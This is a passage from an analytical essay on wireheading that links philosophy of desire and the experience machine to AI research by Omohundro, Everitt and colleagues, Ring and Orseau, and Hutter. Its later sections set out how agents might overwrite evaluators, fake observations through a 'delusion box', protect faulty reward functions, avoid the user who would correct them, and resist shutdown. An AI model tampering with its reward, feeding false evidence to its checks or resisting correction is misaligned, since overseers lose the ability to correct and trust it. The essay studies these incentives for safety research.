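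Butler also observes that self-love can defeat itself, because people who focus constantly on their own interest may miss gratifications that others are free to enjoy. This is a practical obstacle for human hedonists, who usually have to get their pleasure through other things, but not for a robot that can overwrite its evaluator's verdict.

### Russell's discomfort and Wittgenstein's punch

In *The Analysis of Mind* (1921), the philosopher Bertrand Russell argues that human desire is basically a push away from discomfort, and doesn't begin with the thought of something one wants. He sees the same kind of push in a bird building its first nest. The bird can't foresee the chicks it will raise there, he argues, so an impulse must push it through each step.

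Russell defines a "behaviour-cycle" as a series of movements that tends to cause a certain result and continues until it does, unless something interrupts it. The result that ends the cycle, normally by bringing a period of rest, is its "purpose", and the animal "desires" that purpose while the cycle lasts. A hungry animal is restless until it eats, so it desires food. Russell defines discomfort as the property of a sensation that sets off movements that tend to end it. *Russell and Behaviorism* (2022) notes that Russell credited his definitions of discomfort and pleasure to Edward Thorndike, a psychologist who studied how animals learn.

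People can therefore be wrong about what they desire, since only experience shows what ends a discomfort. Russell imagines someone who has been rejected by a lover and is too proud to admit wanting revenge. They feel restless, decide that they want to travel around the world, and find the East disappointing. When they hear that the lover has been rejected too, the tropical islands suddenly seem much more beautiful.

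Ludwig Wittgenstein objected to this kind of theory in *Philosophical Remarks*, which he wrote around 1930. If I want to eat an apple, and someone punches me in the stomach so hard that I lose my appetite, then on Russell's account I wanted the punch all along, because it ended my desire.

Russell's definition makes an exception for interruptions, including death and "accident". But Peter Baumann points out in *Ludwig's Punch and Bertie's Comeback* that deciding something was an accident requires already knowing what the animal was doing. Baumann thinks we could instead deal with the punch by saying that an event satisfies a desire only if it brings pleasure or relief, and the relief results from behavior that the discomfort caused. The punch fails this test because the hungry person did nothing to bring it about.

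This repair isn't enough for an agent that can silence its own evaluator. Suppose the robot's evaluator sounds an internal alarm whenever there is a blue thing in view that the robot hasn't hit, and the robot keeps acting until the alarm stops. If a technician cuts the evaluator's power, the alarm stops, but the repaired theory correctly implies that this wasn't what the robot wanted. If the robot cuts the power itself, the alarm caused the behavior and the behavior ended the alarm, so the theory implies that cutting the power satisfies the robot's desire just as well as hitting the blue thing would. The same follows if the robot accidentally knocks the power wire loose while turning to aim at a blue thing.

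To tell these cases apart, we need to know whether the robot's planner was searching for hits or for silence. Pinyaka's loop doesn't specify this either. Wittgenstein's example shows that what stops an agent isn't necessarily what it wants, but an agent can still want the stopping itself. A person with a headache may want the pain to end and not care how.

### Fulfilment and satisfaction

Baumann takes a second point from Wittgenstein, which he considers more important. In ordinary speech, we can sensibly say "I wished for an apple but a pear has satisfied me". This makes no sense on Russell's account, because if the pear ended the discomfort, the wish was for a pear. Wittgenstein held that a wish already specifies what would fulfil it, even if that never happens.

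Baumann therefore separates fulfilling a desire from satisfying a person. An event fulfils a desire if it makes true what the person wanted to be true. It satisfies the person if it leaves them pleased or relieved. Someone who wants a ham sandwich may eat one and still be hungry, or get a cheese sandwich and be content.

Missing or false information can also make a person's satisfaction differ from the fulfillment of their desire. Suppose a mother wants her son to be safe abroad. If he is safe but his letters get lost, her desire is fulfilled but she is still anxious. If he is in prison and someone forges a cheerful letter from him, she is satisfied although her desire is unfulfilled. Similarly, the robot can hit and get a verdict of a miss, or miss and get a verdict of a hit.

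Butler made a similar point about love of one's neighbor. He wrote that as a virtue it is gratified by the consciousness of trying to do good, but as a natural affection it requires actually doing good. Russell thought that, for most people, believing they are universally admired is easier than being so and gives much of the same satisfaction. He called this a desire for beliefs "as opposed to desire for the actual facts", and thought that satisfying it never completely removes the original discomfort.

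Baumann still finds some truth in Russell's view. "I want to eat an apple, but that won't satisfy me in any way" sounds paradoxical, and Baumann argues that rational people who believe they want something also believe that getting it would satisfy them. This may help explain why people so easily mistake satisfaction for the object of every desire. But the connection is looser than Baumann suggests. People want their grandchildren to do well long after they themselves are dead, when they don't expect to feel anything.

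### The experience machine

In *The Experience Machine*, Robert Nozick (1974) describes a device that would give people any experiences they liked. A user would float in a tank with electrodes attached to the brain, while seeming to write a great novel or make a friend. The user would choose two years of experiences at a time and wouldn't know, while in the tank, that none of it was happening. Nozick expected most readers to refuse, and he concluded that people care about more than how their lives feel from the inside.

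One of his reasons is that people want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. He adds that in some cases we want the experience only because we first want to do the thing, which is close to Butler's view of pleasure. He also imagines a "result machine" that produces in the world whatever results its user would have produced. He thinks this machine would also leave something out, because people want to live their own lives. If so, some human goals concern who brings about a state of the world as well as the state itself.

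Nozick's example bears on both hedonism about well-being, which holds that only pleasure is good for a person in itself, and psychological hedonism, which is a theory about what people want. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* points out that people who turn down the more pleasant life seem to be direct counterexamples to psychological hedonism. A hedonist can answer that they refuse because the thought of the tank distresses them now. But an unpleasant thought can cause a choice without relief from that thought being the aim. An evaluation that guides an agent differs in the same way from an evaluation the agent is trying to obtain.

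Felipe De Brigard tested a different explanation in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010). In his reversed version of the story, a stranger tells you that, by mistake, you have spent your whole life so far in an experience machine, and asks whether you would like to leave. The participants were undergraduates with no previous exposure to philosophy, The Chronicle of Higher Education reported. De Brigard told each group something different about their real lives. Each group had 24 people, according to Dan Weijers's *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018).

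| What participants learned about their real life | Share who chose reality |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% |
| They are in a maximum-security prison | 13% |
| They are a multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% |

If people greatly valued reality for its own sake, most should have chosen to leave the machine, at least when they knew nothing bad about life outside. De Brigard attributes their choices to status quo bias, a preference for the life they already have, whether or not it is real. This bias would lead people to stay where they are, whether inside or outside the machine. In a later chapter, *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), De Brigard adds risk aversion as another possible influence.

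The groups were small. With 24 people, a result of 50% is compatible with a true figure of about 30% to 70%. The prison result, which people sometimes quote on its own, is also weak evidence about whether people value reality for its own sake, because prison is unpleasant. People who left the machine would also lose everyone they knew, which Weijers suggests may explain much of the apparent status quo bias.

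Weijers tested the importance of relationships using the usual scenario, in which people start outside the machine. He asked 140 people whether they should accept a permanent place in a machine that offered far more enjoyable experiences, and 42% said they should. For another 101 people, the scenario added that their family and friends had all moved into machines of their own, and 68% said they should accept. The machine offered the same experiences both times, but life outside was lonelier in the second scenario, so hedonism can explain the difference as well as the view that people value real relationships can.

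To test whether people value reality apart from pleasure, the two lives have to be equally pleasant. In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) asked 81 people to advise Boris, a stranger who had spent half his life in a machine and half in reality and would be equally happy in either from now on. Seventy-three said he should choose reality. In an earlier version by Weijers, where the machine was much more enjoyable, 54.5% of 82 people recommended the machine.

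The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that Rowland's result is badly compromised because participants couldn't answer that the two lives were equally good. Rowland replies that people who saw no difference should have split about evenly, and that only one of the 73 participants wrote that it made no difference. That is a good reply, but even a slight preference for reality would decide between otherwise equal lives. Participants also judged what was best for Boris, which is only indirect evidence of what they want themselves.

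Together, the surveys suggest that many people value both pleasure and reality, much as a robot could value both hits and verdicts. De Brigard's results weaken Nozick's evidence that people value reality, but they don't give much support to psychological hedonism. Someone who turns down a millionaire's life in Monaco to keep the life they know isn't obviously maximizing pleasure.

### Electrodes, wanting and liking

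Pinyaka had appealed to human reward centers, an idea that goes back to an experiment on rats that James Olds and Peter Milner, psychologists at McGill University, reported in 1954. They implanted electrodes in the rats' brains and put each rat in a box with a lever that switched on an electric current. Some rats with electrodes in the septal area, deep in the forebrain, pressed the lever hundreds of times an hour, and they soon stopped when the experimenters turned the current off. In 1965 Aryeh Routtenberg and Janet Lindy gave hungry rats a short daily session with one lever for food and another for brain stimulation, and some rats chose the stimulation so often that they starved.

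These rats may not have enjoyed the current, even though they look like animals that have found their true goal and a shortcut to it. Later research separated how strongly an animal is drawn to something from how much it enjoys it, which Kent Berridge and his colleagues called "wanting" and "liking". They measured liking by a rat's facial reactions, since rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. In 1989 Berridge, Isabel Venier and Terry Robinson reported on rats that had lost nearly all of their dopamine, a chemical that carries signals in the brain. These rats no longer ate by themselves, but they still reacted normally when the researchers put something sweet in their mouths. In 1991 Berridge and Elliot Valenstein found the opposite pattern in rats whose hypothalamus was stimulated. The stimulation made them eat more but did not increase their signs of enjoying the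 taste.

Frequent lever-pressing is therefore poor evidence of pleasure and weak evidence that reward is the terminal goal. The current might make the rat more likely to repeat whatever it has just done, or make the lever attractive, even if the rat isn't pressing the lever to get the current. A better test would be whether a rat takes a new route to the stimulation the first time it can work out that the route leads there.

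Even if a rat passed this test, that would only show that it wanted the stimulation after experiencing it. It wouldn't follow that the rat had previously looked for food for the sake of a signal in its brain. A person addicted to heroin may come to want it above everything else, but that doesn't mean they had only ever wanted their friends as a substitute for heroin.

### Signal or target

In his May 2026 talk *Evidentialism about Reward*, Paul de Font-Reaulx asked what in humans corresponds to a reinforcement-learning agent's reward. In the standard theory, reward is both the signal an agent learns from and the quantity it tries to maximize. De Font-Reaulx thinks it is hard to find one thing in people that plays both roles.

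Nativism, as he calls it, identifies reward with innate signals that food, sex or injury set off. These signals are simple enough to learn from, but as targets they imply psychological hedonism. Love and science would be mere means to the signals, and the best possible life would be spent pressing a button that produced them. The goal-based view identifies reward with achieving goals that people acquire, such as their children's flourishing. This gives people more plausible targets but doesn't explain where the goals come from. If people learn their goals, that learning already needs a target, which a goal was supposed to provide.

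In *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, Sara Aronowitz (2024) gives another reason to doubt that a reward signal contains everything a person values. She describes Masha, who has given up religious Judaism but still plans lunch by asking herself "meat or dairy?" Aronowitz argues that some of Masha's old values survive in the way she divides up her options, whatever rewards she now attaches to them.

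De Font-Reaulx himself proposes that reward signals are evidence. The brain uses signals from the eye to estimate distance, but it represents the distance, not the signals. Similarly, he suggests, the mind uses reward signals to estimate "basic value", a hidden quantity that it tries to maximize. Someone who wants a donut may want it less after reading that it has 600 calories, even though no new reward signal has arrived. On this view, a rational agent wouldn't press the button, because doing so would only give it misleading evidence about basic value.

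This avoids treating the signal as the goal, but much depends on what basic value is. De Font-Reaulx defines it by its role in the mind, as a quantity that regulates motivation in proportion to its size. He leaves open whether anything in the world makes an estimate of it correct. His case against wireheading needs an answer to that question, because evidence can mislead an agent only if estimates of basic value can be wrong. The agent also has to recognize that the signal is faulty. De Font-Reaulx acknowledges that if healthy eating has basic value but the signal responds to sugar, an agent that learns from the signal alone won't arrive at the right values.

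## Judging plans with the evaluator or predicting what it will say

De Font-Reaulx's rational agent uses reward signals to guide its choices without trying to produce them. Engineers can build a robot that uses its evaluator in much the same way, or one that aims only at getting a favorable output from its evaluator. The two robots can contain exactly the same evaluator and differ in how their planners use it.

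In the first design, the planner treats the evaluator as one more thing in the world to make predictions about. It estimates how likely the evaluator is to return each verdict v after an action a, counting "true" as 1 and "false" as 0. It then picks the action with the highest value of

Σ P(v | a) · v

The probability takes in everything that might affect the verdict, including changes that the robot itself makes to the evaluator.

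In the second design, the planner runs the evaluator while it is still planning. It predicts the camera images o that might follow each action, passes them to the evaluator's present program, E, and picks the action with the highest value of

Σ P(o | a) · E(o)

E stands for the program as it is now, even when the planner considers a future in which that program no longer exists. Changing the evaluator therefore can't raise an action's score unless it also changes the image.

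With the forecasts from the earlier table, the four actions score as follows.

| Action | Predicting the verdict | Judging the predicted image |
|---|---|---|
| Shoot a blue thing in view | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Tint the lens blue and fire anywhere | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Overwrite the verdict | 1.00 | 0 |
| Shoot a known blue target out of view | 0 | 0 |

The columns differ only in the row for overwriting the verdict. This action makes the evaluator certain to return true, so the predicting robot chooses it. The judging robot predicts that overwriting will lead to a camera image with no hit in it. Its present evaluator returns false for such an image, so the action scores 0.

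The judging robot tints the lens instead, because its evaluator still receives only an image and a tinted lens produces images that show hits. This design removes the incentive to tamper with the evaluator but leaves the incentive to feed it false observations, which needs a different remedy.

The second design is also harder for the planner, which has to predict an image with enough detail for E to tell a hit from a miss. A planner that predicts E's verdict has to get only one bit right.

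### Why an agent would protect its utility function

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) made an early general argument that capable agents would leave their own goals alone in *The basic AI drives*. He argued that almost all advanced AI systems would protect their utility functions from modification and their systems for measuring utility from corruption.

His reasoning resembles Yudkowsky's explanation of why an AI would judge a change to its goals by the goals it already has. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a workshop talk from that year, Omohundro (2009) gives the example of a book-loving agent that would work against its original goal if an arsonist persuaded it to burn books.

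The same talk includes a chess robot with an internal register that counts its wins. If its utility function is the number in the register, the robot can increment the register without playing chess. Omohundro said that designers avoid this problem by writing the utility function in terms of what they want to happen in the world. The robot that tints its lens shows why this is hard. Its engineers wanted it to hit blue things, but the program they wrote can only judge pictures.

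Omohundro listed three exceptions, all arising because a utility function has a physical form, such as bits in a memory chip. An agent's utility function might depend on those bits, for example on how long they equal zero. An agent with a very large utility function might delete the parts it expects never to need, to free storage. In the third exception, which he credited to Carl Shulman, an agent in a conflict gives itself a desire for revenge, even revenge that would leave it worse off, and shows this desire to its opponent as a deterrent.

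*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013), a later post, adds cases in which agents under pressure might change their goals. A very poor system might accept payment to promote a marketer's products, and a defeated military system might accept new goals that keep some of its old ones if the alternative is destruction. All of these cases are exceptions to the rule that agents keep their utility functions, but the agent still judges the change by its present function and makes it because that function favors the result.

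The judging robot follows that second rule, but the predicting robot doesn't when it considers what to do to its evaluator. Omohundro's conclusion about measuring systems therefore depends on how designers set up the agent.

### Observation-utility agents

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, argued that reinforcement learning can only define agents whose goal is to maximize expected reward, and that this goal doesn't match human goals. Dewey proposed instead the observation-utility agent, which has a utility function that assigns a number to each possible history of its actions and observations. The agent predicts which histories each action might lead to and scores them with its current function. The judging robot is a simple example, with a history only one image long.

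One critic replied that any such agent would still be a reward maximizer once someone built it. The machine needs one piece of hardware to calculate expected values and another to pick the action with the highest value. The critic viewed the first as a source of reward and the second as an agent trying to get it.

Like pinyaka, the critic confuses using an evaluation to choose with wanting to receive an evaluation. If the robot considered a plan to rewrite the first part, the first part would score that plan before any rewriting took place.

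A more damaging objection comes from an early version of the paper, in which Dewey himself proved that any agent can be described as an observation-utility agent. For any agent, one can define a utility function that gives 1 to a history if every action in it is the one the agent would have taken, and 0 otherwise. The agent maximizes this function by behaving exactly as it already does.

Alexander's original blue-shooting robot, which has no planner, counts as an observation-utility agent if we assign utility 1 to histories in which it fires whenever the blue value passes the threshold. The robot that overwrites its verdict also counts as one, so calling a machine an observation-utility agent doesn't help predict whether it will wirehead.

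Readers argued about how much this proof matters. One compared the constructed function to the target that the Texas sharpshooter paints around the holes after firing at a barn. You have to work out what the agent will do before you can calculate the utilities, so they can't help you predict its behavior. Another answered that a machine built to this recipe would still assign a utility to each action and take the best one. That is true, but it only shows that any agent can be described this way. The prediction that the judging robot won't overwrite its verdict comes from knowing, more specifically, that its utility function is E applied to camera images and that its planner actually uses E to choose.

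### Hedonistic, ignorant and realistic agents

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) works out mathematically when Omohundro's argument holds. In one of its models, the agent's every action does something in the world and also chooses the utility function the agent will have at the next step. The agent can choose any function at any time, which exaggerates what a real machine could do. This makes the paper's main positive result more reassuring, because the result covers agents that have every opportunity to change their goals.

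The paper's example is an intelligent agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. A bug in the interface lets the agent type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether the agent uses the command depends on how it calculates the value of doing so, and the paper defines three ways to calculate this value.

A hedonistic agent scores each future moment with the utility function it will have at that moment. An ignorant agent scores the future with its present utility function and predicts that it will keep choosing actions as it does now, even if it modifies itself. A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but it correctly predicts how its modified self would behave.

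Suppose the blue-shooting robot has ten shots left. On average, it hits a blue thing with eight of them if it aims and with one if it fires without aiming. It can make the edit considered earlier, so that any shot counts as a success, and it would then stop aiming. The figures below show how many successes each kind of agent expects, assuming the robot applies each criterion accurately.

| Agent | Utility function used | Future behavior assumed | Keep the criterion | Change the criterion |
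|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Future | Either | 8 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Present | Unchanged | 8 | 8 |
| Realistic | Present | Changed | 8 | 1 |

The hedonistic robot makes the change. The ignorant robot is indifferent because it expects to keep aiming. If it happens to make the change, it will actually score 1 by its old criterion. The realistic robot foresees this score and refuses the change.

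The paper's theorems extend these results to agents in general. Utility at each step is between 0 and 1, and a discount factor γ below 1 makes later steps count for less. The highest possible total is then 1/(1 − γ), or 10 if γ is 0.9. A hedonistic agent can always reach this maximum by giving itself a utility function that returns 1 in every situation. Everitt, Filan and colleagues worry most about a version of this agent that afterwards cares only about surviving to keep receiving perfect scores. They also allow for a more harmless version that doesn't mind being switched off.

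They prove that a self-modification makes no difference to the value an ignorant agent calculates, so the agent may damage itself by accident. They also prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also be optimal by its original utility function, in all the situations it actually reaches. Bill Hibbard had already shown that such an agent has at least one optimal policy that never modifies itself. The new theorem covers all its optimal policies, however the agent breaks ties, and it allows harmless changes such as making the code run faster.

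The proof assumes that the agent knows what each modification would do. A real machine would have to learn this and could get it wrong. The proof also shows only that the agent will keep its utility function, not that it will leave the function's inputs alone. The chess agent's utility function is the reward it receives from the chess program. A realistic chess agent won't replace that function, but it might alter the chess program so that it sends a reward of 1 for a lost game.

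The blue-shooting robot could have the same weakness. Suppose its evaluator is a separate device that sends verdicts to the planner along a wire, and its engineers set the utility at 1 whenever the word "true" arrives. The robot could keep this utility function and still gain by rigging the device, because a "true" from a rigged device also yields a utility of 1. Judging plans by its present utility function stops the robot from overwriting the verdict only if that function contains the evaluator's criterion, rather than just referring to the evaluator's output.

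### Using the evaluator and mentioning it

Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, compares this difference to the one between using a word and mentioning it. "Paris is in France" uses the name to talk about a city, while "'Paris' has five letters" mentions the name itself. The judging robot uses the actual program to judge its plans. The predicting robot tries to get a good result from whatever program is in the evaluator, even if that program always returns true.

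Similarly, someone who wants to buy everything on a shopping list can finish early by crossing things out, but someone who wants milk and eggs gains nothing by doing that, even if they also check the list in every aisle.

Demski calls this the easy problem of wireheading, because designers who have a program for the utility function can solve it by building that program into the planner. He calls it the hard problem when they have no such program, for example because the evaluator is a person. A predicting agent has an incentive to tamper with the evaluator that a judging agent lacks. Designers could try to work around this incentive by punishing tampering or by convincing the agent that tampering is impossible.

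One participant in an online discussion doubted that an agent would keep judging plans by its present utility function. The participant imagined an agent that fully understands its own implementation, with a present utility function, F0, and an easier alternative, F1. Switching from F0 to F1 scores low under F0 but high under F1. The participant argued that a fully self-aware agent would compare many such functions and adopt whichever one gave it the most utility. On this view, humans don't do this because we can't rewrite ourselves and because one of our terminal goals is never to change our utility function, a goal that a machine needn't share.

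Other participants replied, much as Yudkowsky does, that the agent has to make this choice with F0, which ranks a future full of what F1 rewards near the bottom. Comparing scores from different functions is also arbitrary. If F1 were F0 with every score multiplied by a thousand, its scores would be far higher, but an agent that switched to it would behave exactly as before.

An agent built to prefer high scores, no matter which function produces them, would make the switch, but it would have been hedonistic, in the 2016 paper's sense, from the start. An agent can also refuse the switch without having a special terminal goal of never changing. In their theorem about realistic agents, Everitt, Filan and colleagues use utility functions that ignore self-modification, and the agents still avoid harmful changes because they consider what their modified selves would do.

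### Rocks and diamonds

In their 2021 paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to work out which of these incentives a reinforcement-learning agent would have. These diagrams show what affects what in a decision. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the quantities it tries to maximize, and circles for everything else. A solid arrow means that one thing can influence another, and a dotted arrow into a square shows what the agent knows when it decides.

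In these diagrams, an agent can have an instrumental goal to influence something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of the agent's decisions to one of its rewards. For the predicting robot, such a path runs from the action through the evaluator's program to the verdict. For the judging robot, the path to its score runs through the camera image but not through the evaluator's future program. Being on such a path doesn't prove that the agent has an incentive to influence something, because an arrow only means that an influence is possible.

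Everitt and colleagues illustrate the test with a gridworld, a simple simulated world made of square tiles. The agent pushes rocks and diamonds around, and its users want diamonds, but not rocks, in a goal area. At each step the agent receives

R = Θ_diamond · (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock · (rocks in the goal area)

The two Θs are settings of +1 or −1, and each has its own tile on the grid. If the agent steps on one of these tiles, that setting flips. The settings start out wrong, so rocks increase reward and diamonds reduce it. A user stands on another tile, and if the agent passes over it, the user corrects both settings.

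The grid has one diamond and two rocks. Under the initial settings, the agent can get a reward of at most 2 per step, by bringing in both rocks. If it lets the user correct the settings, it can get at most 1, for the diamond. If it avoids the user and flips the diamond setting, all three objects earn reward and it can get 3. An agent that maximizes the reward it will receive therefore does this and collects all three. Everitt and colleagues call this reward-function tampering.

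Their first remedy is current-reward-function optimization, an idea they trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 work on programs that can rewrite any part of their own code. Let S_t be the world state at step t and Θ_t the settings at that step. A standard agent maximizes the sum of R(S_t; Θ_t) over future steps. At step k, the redesigned agent maximizes the sum of R(S_t; Θ_k), so it scores every future state with the settings from step k. This is the judging robot's formula applied to rewards over time. Flipping the diamond setting no longer raises the agent's score for a future with the diamond in the goal area, because the agent scores that future with the old setting.

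The change removes the direct path from the agent's decision through the future settings to its reward, but an indirect path remains. Tomorrow's settings will determine what the agent does tomorrow, which affects how many rocks end up in the goal area. An agent that takes this into account has a reason to keep its settings as they are. In the gridworld, it stays off the setting tiles, but it still gathers rocks, which is the wrong task, and walks around the user, who is the only person who could correct it.

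### Resisting correction, or ignoring it

The main drawback of judging the future by a present standard is that the agent protects a faulty standard as carefully as a good one. Omohundro gives the example of a chess robot whose owner wants it to play checkers as well. The robot resists because the change would mean less chess.

Suppose the blue-shooting robot's evaluator misclassifies green bottles as blue. The robot expects this evaluator to count eight successes in its next ten shots, three of them on bottles. If the engineers fix the error, the robot will stop shooting bottles, and its present evaluator would count only five successes. The robot therefore has a reason to prevent the repair, even if it knows the engineers never wanted it to shoot bottles, because that knowledge affects its predictions but not the evaluator that scores them.

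Everitt, Filan and colleagues point out two related problems. If designers intend an agent's utility function to change as it learns what they value, a realistic agent will have an incentive to modify itself so that it no longer learns. It may also stop itself from exploring, since trying unfamiliar actions usually lowers expected utility in the short run.

Designers can't avoid the problem by giving the agent no initial values. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, notes that such an agent would have no motivation to do anything, including learn. He thinks the problem is worse for an agent that has to update its values while it works, because its current values have many chances to influence what it learns.

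Everitt and colleagues describe a variant that ignores future changes to its objective. At each step it chooses as if its current reward function will guide all its later actions, although those actions will follow whatever function it has by then. The idea comes from work by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong on agents that people can safely interrupt. By its own calculation, the agent gains nothing from blocking or causing a change. In the gridworld, it heads for the rocks and passes over the user, who is in its path. The user corrects the settings, and from then on the agent gathers diamonds.

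This agent closely resembles the one the 2016 paper calls ignorant, since it uses its present utility function and assumes that its policy won't change. The 2016 paper treats this indifference as a danger because the agent may damage itself, while the later paper treats it as a way to keep the agent open to correction. The agent can know that an engineer is about to change its reward function and still leave this out of its plans, so it needn't be ignorant in the ordinary sense.

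Both papers are right about the consequences. An agent that won't go out of its way to avoid the user won't do so to avoid an accident either. If the shortest route to the rocks crossed a tile that scrambled its settings, the agent would still take that route. It also has no reason to help with its own correction, such as by going to a workshop for repairs. And it can waste effort by spending many steps pushing rocks into the goal area, only to push them out again after an update. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let users change it.

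They show that the ignoring agent has no incentive to influence its reward function under two assumptions, and Omohundro's exceptions each violate one of them. The first assumption is that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's own actions, which is false if an opponent can read the function and be deterred by it. The second is that rewards depend on the state of the world and not on the reward function itself, which is false for an agent that wants its stored utility function to equal zero. For an agent that does take future changes into account, the result that its only incentive regarding the function is to preserve it requires a third assumption, that the reward function carries no information about how the world will develop. Otherwise the agent might alter the function just to learn something from the user's reaction.

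Engineers may end up with one variant or the other without meaning to. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses of two standard learning algorithms, SARSA and Q-learning. SARSA learns from the action the agent actually takes next, and some versions may naturally take future changes into account. Q-learning learns as if the agent will take the best available action next, and may naturally ignore those changes. An engineer who picks between the two algorithms for speed or stability may therefore also be deciding whether the agent will resist correction.

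## Goals about observations and goals about the world

A robot that judges plans with its present evaluator won't overwrite the evaluator's output, but it will tint its camera lens, because the evaluator scores camera images and a tinted lens produces images that score well. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) examines the extreme case of this weakness, in which agents can make their observations show anything they like. Its agents are variations on AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000.

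### AIXI

Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives an informal account of how AIXI works. At each step it takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. It starts out with no knowledge of its surroundings, so it treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about what produces these observations and rewards. It discards each program whose output conflicts with what it has received so far, and gives every remaining program q the weight

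2^(−ℓ(q))

where ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits. Simple hypotheses therefore count for more. A program that is ten bits longer than another gets 1/1,024 of its weight. AIXI then averages the total future reward over the remaining programs and takes the action that leads to the highest average, assuming that it will also choose well later.

AIXI is optimal on average over all computable environments weighted in this way, as *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains, but it doesn't get the highest possible reward in every one. It isn't computable, so no computer can run it exactly. Theorists still find it useful, because if even AIXI fails to do what its designers wanted, the cause can't be a lack of intelligence.

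### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau place an imaginary device, the delusion box, between the agent and the rest of its environment. The environment sends out an observation o_e, and the agent receives

o = d(o_e)

At first the function d passes everything on unchanged. But each of the agent's actions includes a new program for d, so the agent can replace its observations with any others. The tinted lens is a crude version of d, since it changes colors but can't produce a new image.

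The paper considers four agents with different goals. The reward agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation and tries to get as much reward as possible over a fixed number of future steps. It programs the box to replace the reward with 1. It can leave the rest of the observation unchanged and so still see the world accurately.

The goal agent gets a utility of 1, only once, when its observations pass a certain test. Each step of delay halves the value of passing. The box can produce the shortest series of observations that passes, which may be much quicker than doing the task. If faking success takes three steps and real success takes ten, the agent will use the box once it thinks the chance that the box exists is above 2^(3−10), or 1/128. Like the robot that tints its lens, this agent falsifies the evidence without changing its test.

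The prediction agent gets a utility of 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. Real environments are complicated, so it programs the box to show it something monotonous.

The knowledge agent's goal is to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as it can by some distant time. It learns most from observations it couldn't have predicted. It learns little about anything else from the output of a program it wrote itself, so using the box constantly would work against its goal. Ring and Orseau argue only that the optimal version of this agent won't use the box consistently, so it could still try the box out.

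"Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents" concludes that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best design for artificial general intelligence. But most designers want a machine to do a particular task. If a robot meant to shoot blue things wanted only knowledge, it would shoot them only when it could learn something from the shot.

### When the reward agent uses the box

The reward agent may not be sure that the box exists. Let P be the probability it gives to the box existing, and r the average reward it expects per step if the box exists but it doesn't use it. If it tries to use the box, it gets 1 per step if the box is there and at worst 0 if it isn't, so its expected reward is at least P. If it doesn't try, it gets r if there is a box and at best 1 if there isn't. Its expected reward is then at most

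P · r + (1 − P) · 1 = 1 − P(1 − r)

The agent is certain to use the box once the first figure exceeds the second, which means P > 1 − P(1 − r). Rearranging gives

P > 1/(2 − r)

For r = 0.5, the threshold is 1/1.5, or about 0.67. It rises to about 0.91 for r = 0.9, because an agent that already does well has less to gain.

These figures are upper limits, since the derivation makes the most generous assumption about the agent's reward without the box. If the agent expects 0.5 per step whether or not the box exists, it will try the box as soon as P exceeds 0.5. The agent can also raise P by exploring, so a high threshold may only delay the attempt. Increasing the reward for honest work doesn't remove the incentive to try the box unless honest work earns the maximum.

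### What is left to do after a guaranteed reward

An agent that gets the maximum reward from its box can gain nothing more from its task, but it can still lose the box. To study this, Ring and Orseau let the environment read and rewrite the agent's program. They define a survival agent, which gets a utility of 1 at each step if its program is still the original and 0 otherwise. They also describe a special case in which the reward agent behaves exactly like the survival agent.

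In this case, the environment can replace the reward agent's program only with a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box to output 0. The reward agent can also fake its reward without losing any real information about its surroundings. It therefore gets a reward of 1 when its program is intact and 0 otherwise, just like the survival agent. If both agents already know how their environment works, they choose the same actions.

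The survival result holds under narrow conditions, but its reasoning applies more widely. JoshuaZ had worried that a wireheading AI might try to control everything around it so that nothing could interrupt it, and the result describes an agent with that motive. Ring and Orseau suggest that a goal agent might look for a safe state before using the box, for example by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. The goal and prediction agents have an extra difficulty because they delude themselves by replacing their observations, so they can't watch for danger at the same time.

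*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives an example of why a reward maximizer avoids being shut down. A safe action always gives a reward of 1. A risky action gives a reward of 2, but has a 50% chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. If the first reward is weighted by 1/2 and each later reward has half the weight of the one before, always choosing the safe action has an expected value of 1, compared with 2/3 for always choosing the risky one.

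This preference depends on how the rewards compare with the value of being shut down. Wyeth and Hutter cite earlier work in which agents whose rewards were all negative became suicidal, because death counted as 0. A reward maximizer that receives 1 per step would lose a lot of reward if shut down, but its designers could choose a different reward scale.

Hutter expected an AIXI robot not to "take drugs", by which he meant hacking its reward system. He reasoned that this would lead to death and so to little long-term reward, though he also referred readers to Ring and Orseau. His prediction is compatible with theirs, because the delusion box doesn't harm the reward agent or impair its reasoning, so the agent doesn't have the robot's reason to avoid it.

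### Computing utility from a model of the world

In *Universal agents and utility functions*, Heinisch compares AIXI's rewards to bars on a screen. AIXI maximizes the height of the bars without connecting them to anything in the environment. Heinisch proposed giving it a utility function instead, and Wyeth and Hutter have since worked out the mathematics for a wide class of utility functions over histories of actions and observations. But replacing reward with a utility function isn't enough to prevent self-delusion. Ring and Orseau's goal agent has no reward signal but still uses the delusion box, because its utility function depends only on what it observes.

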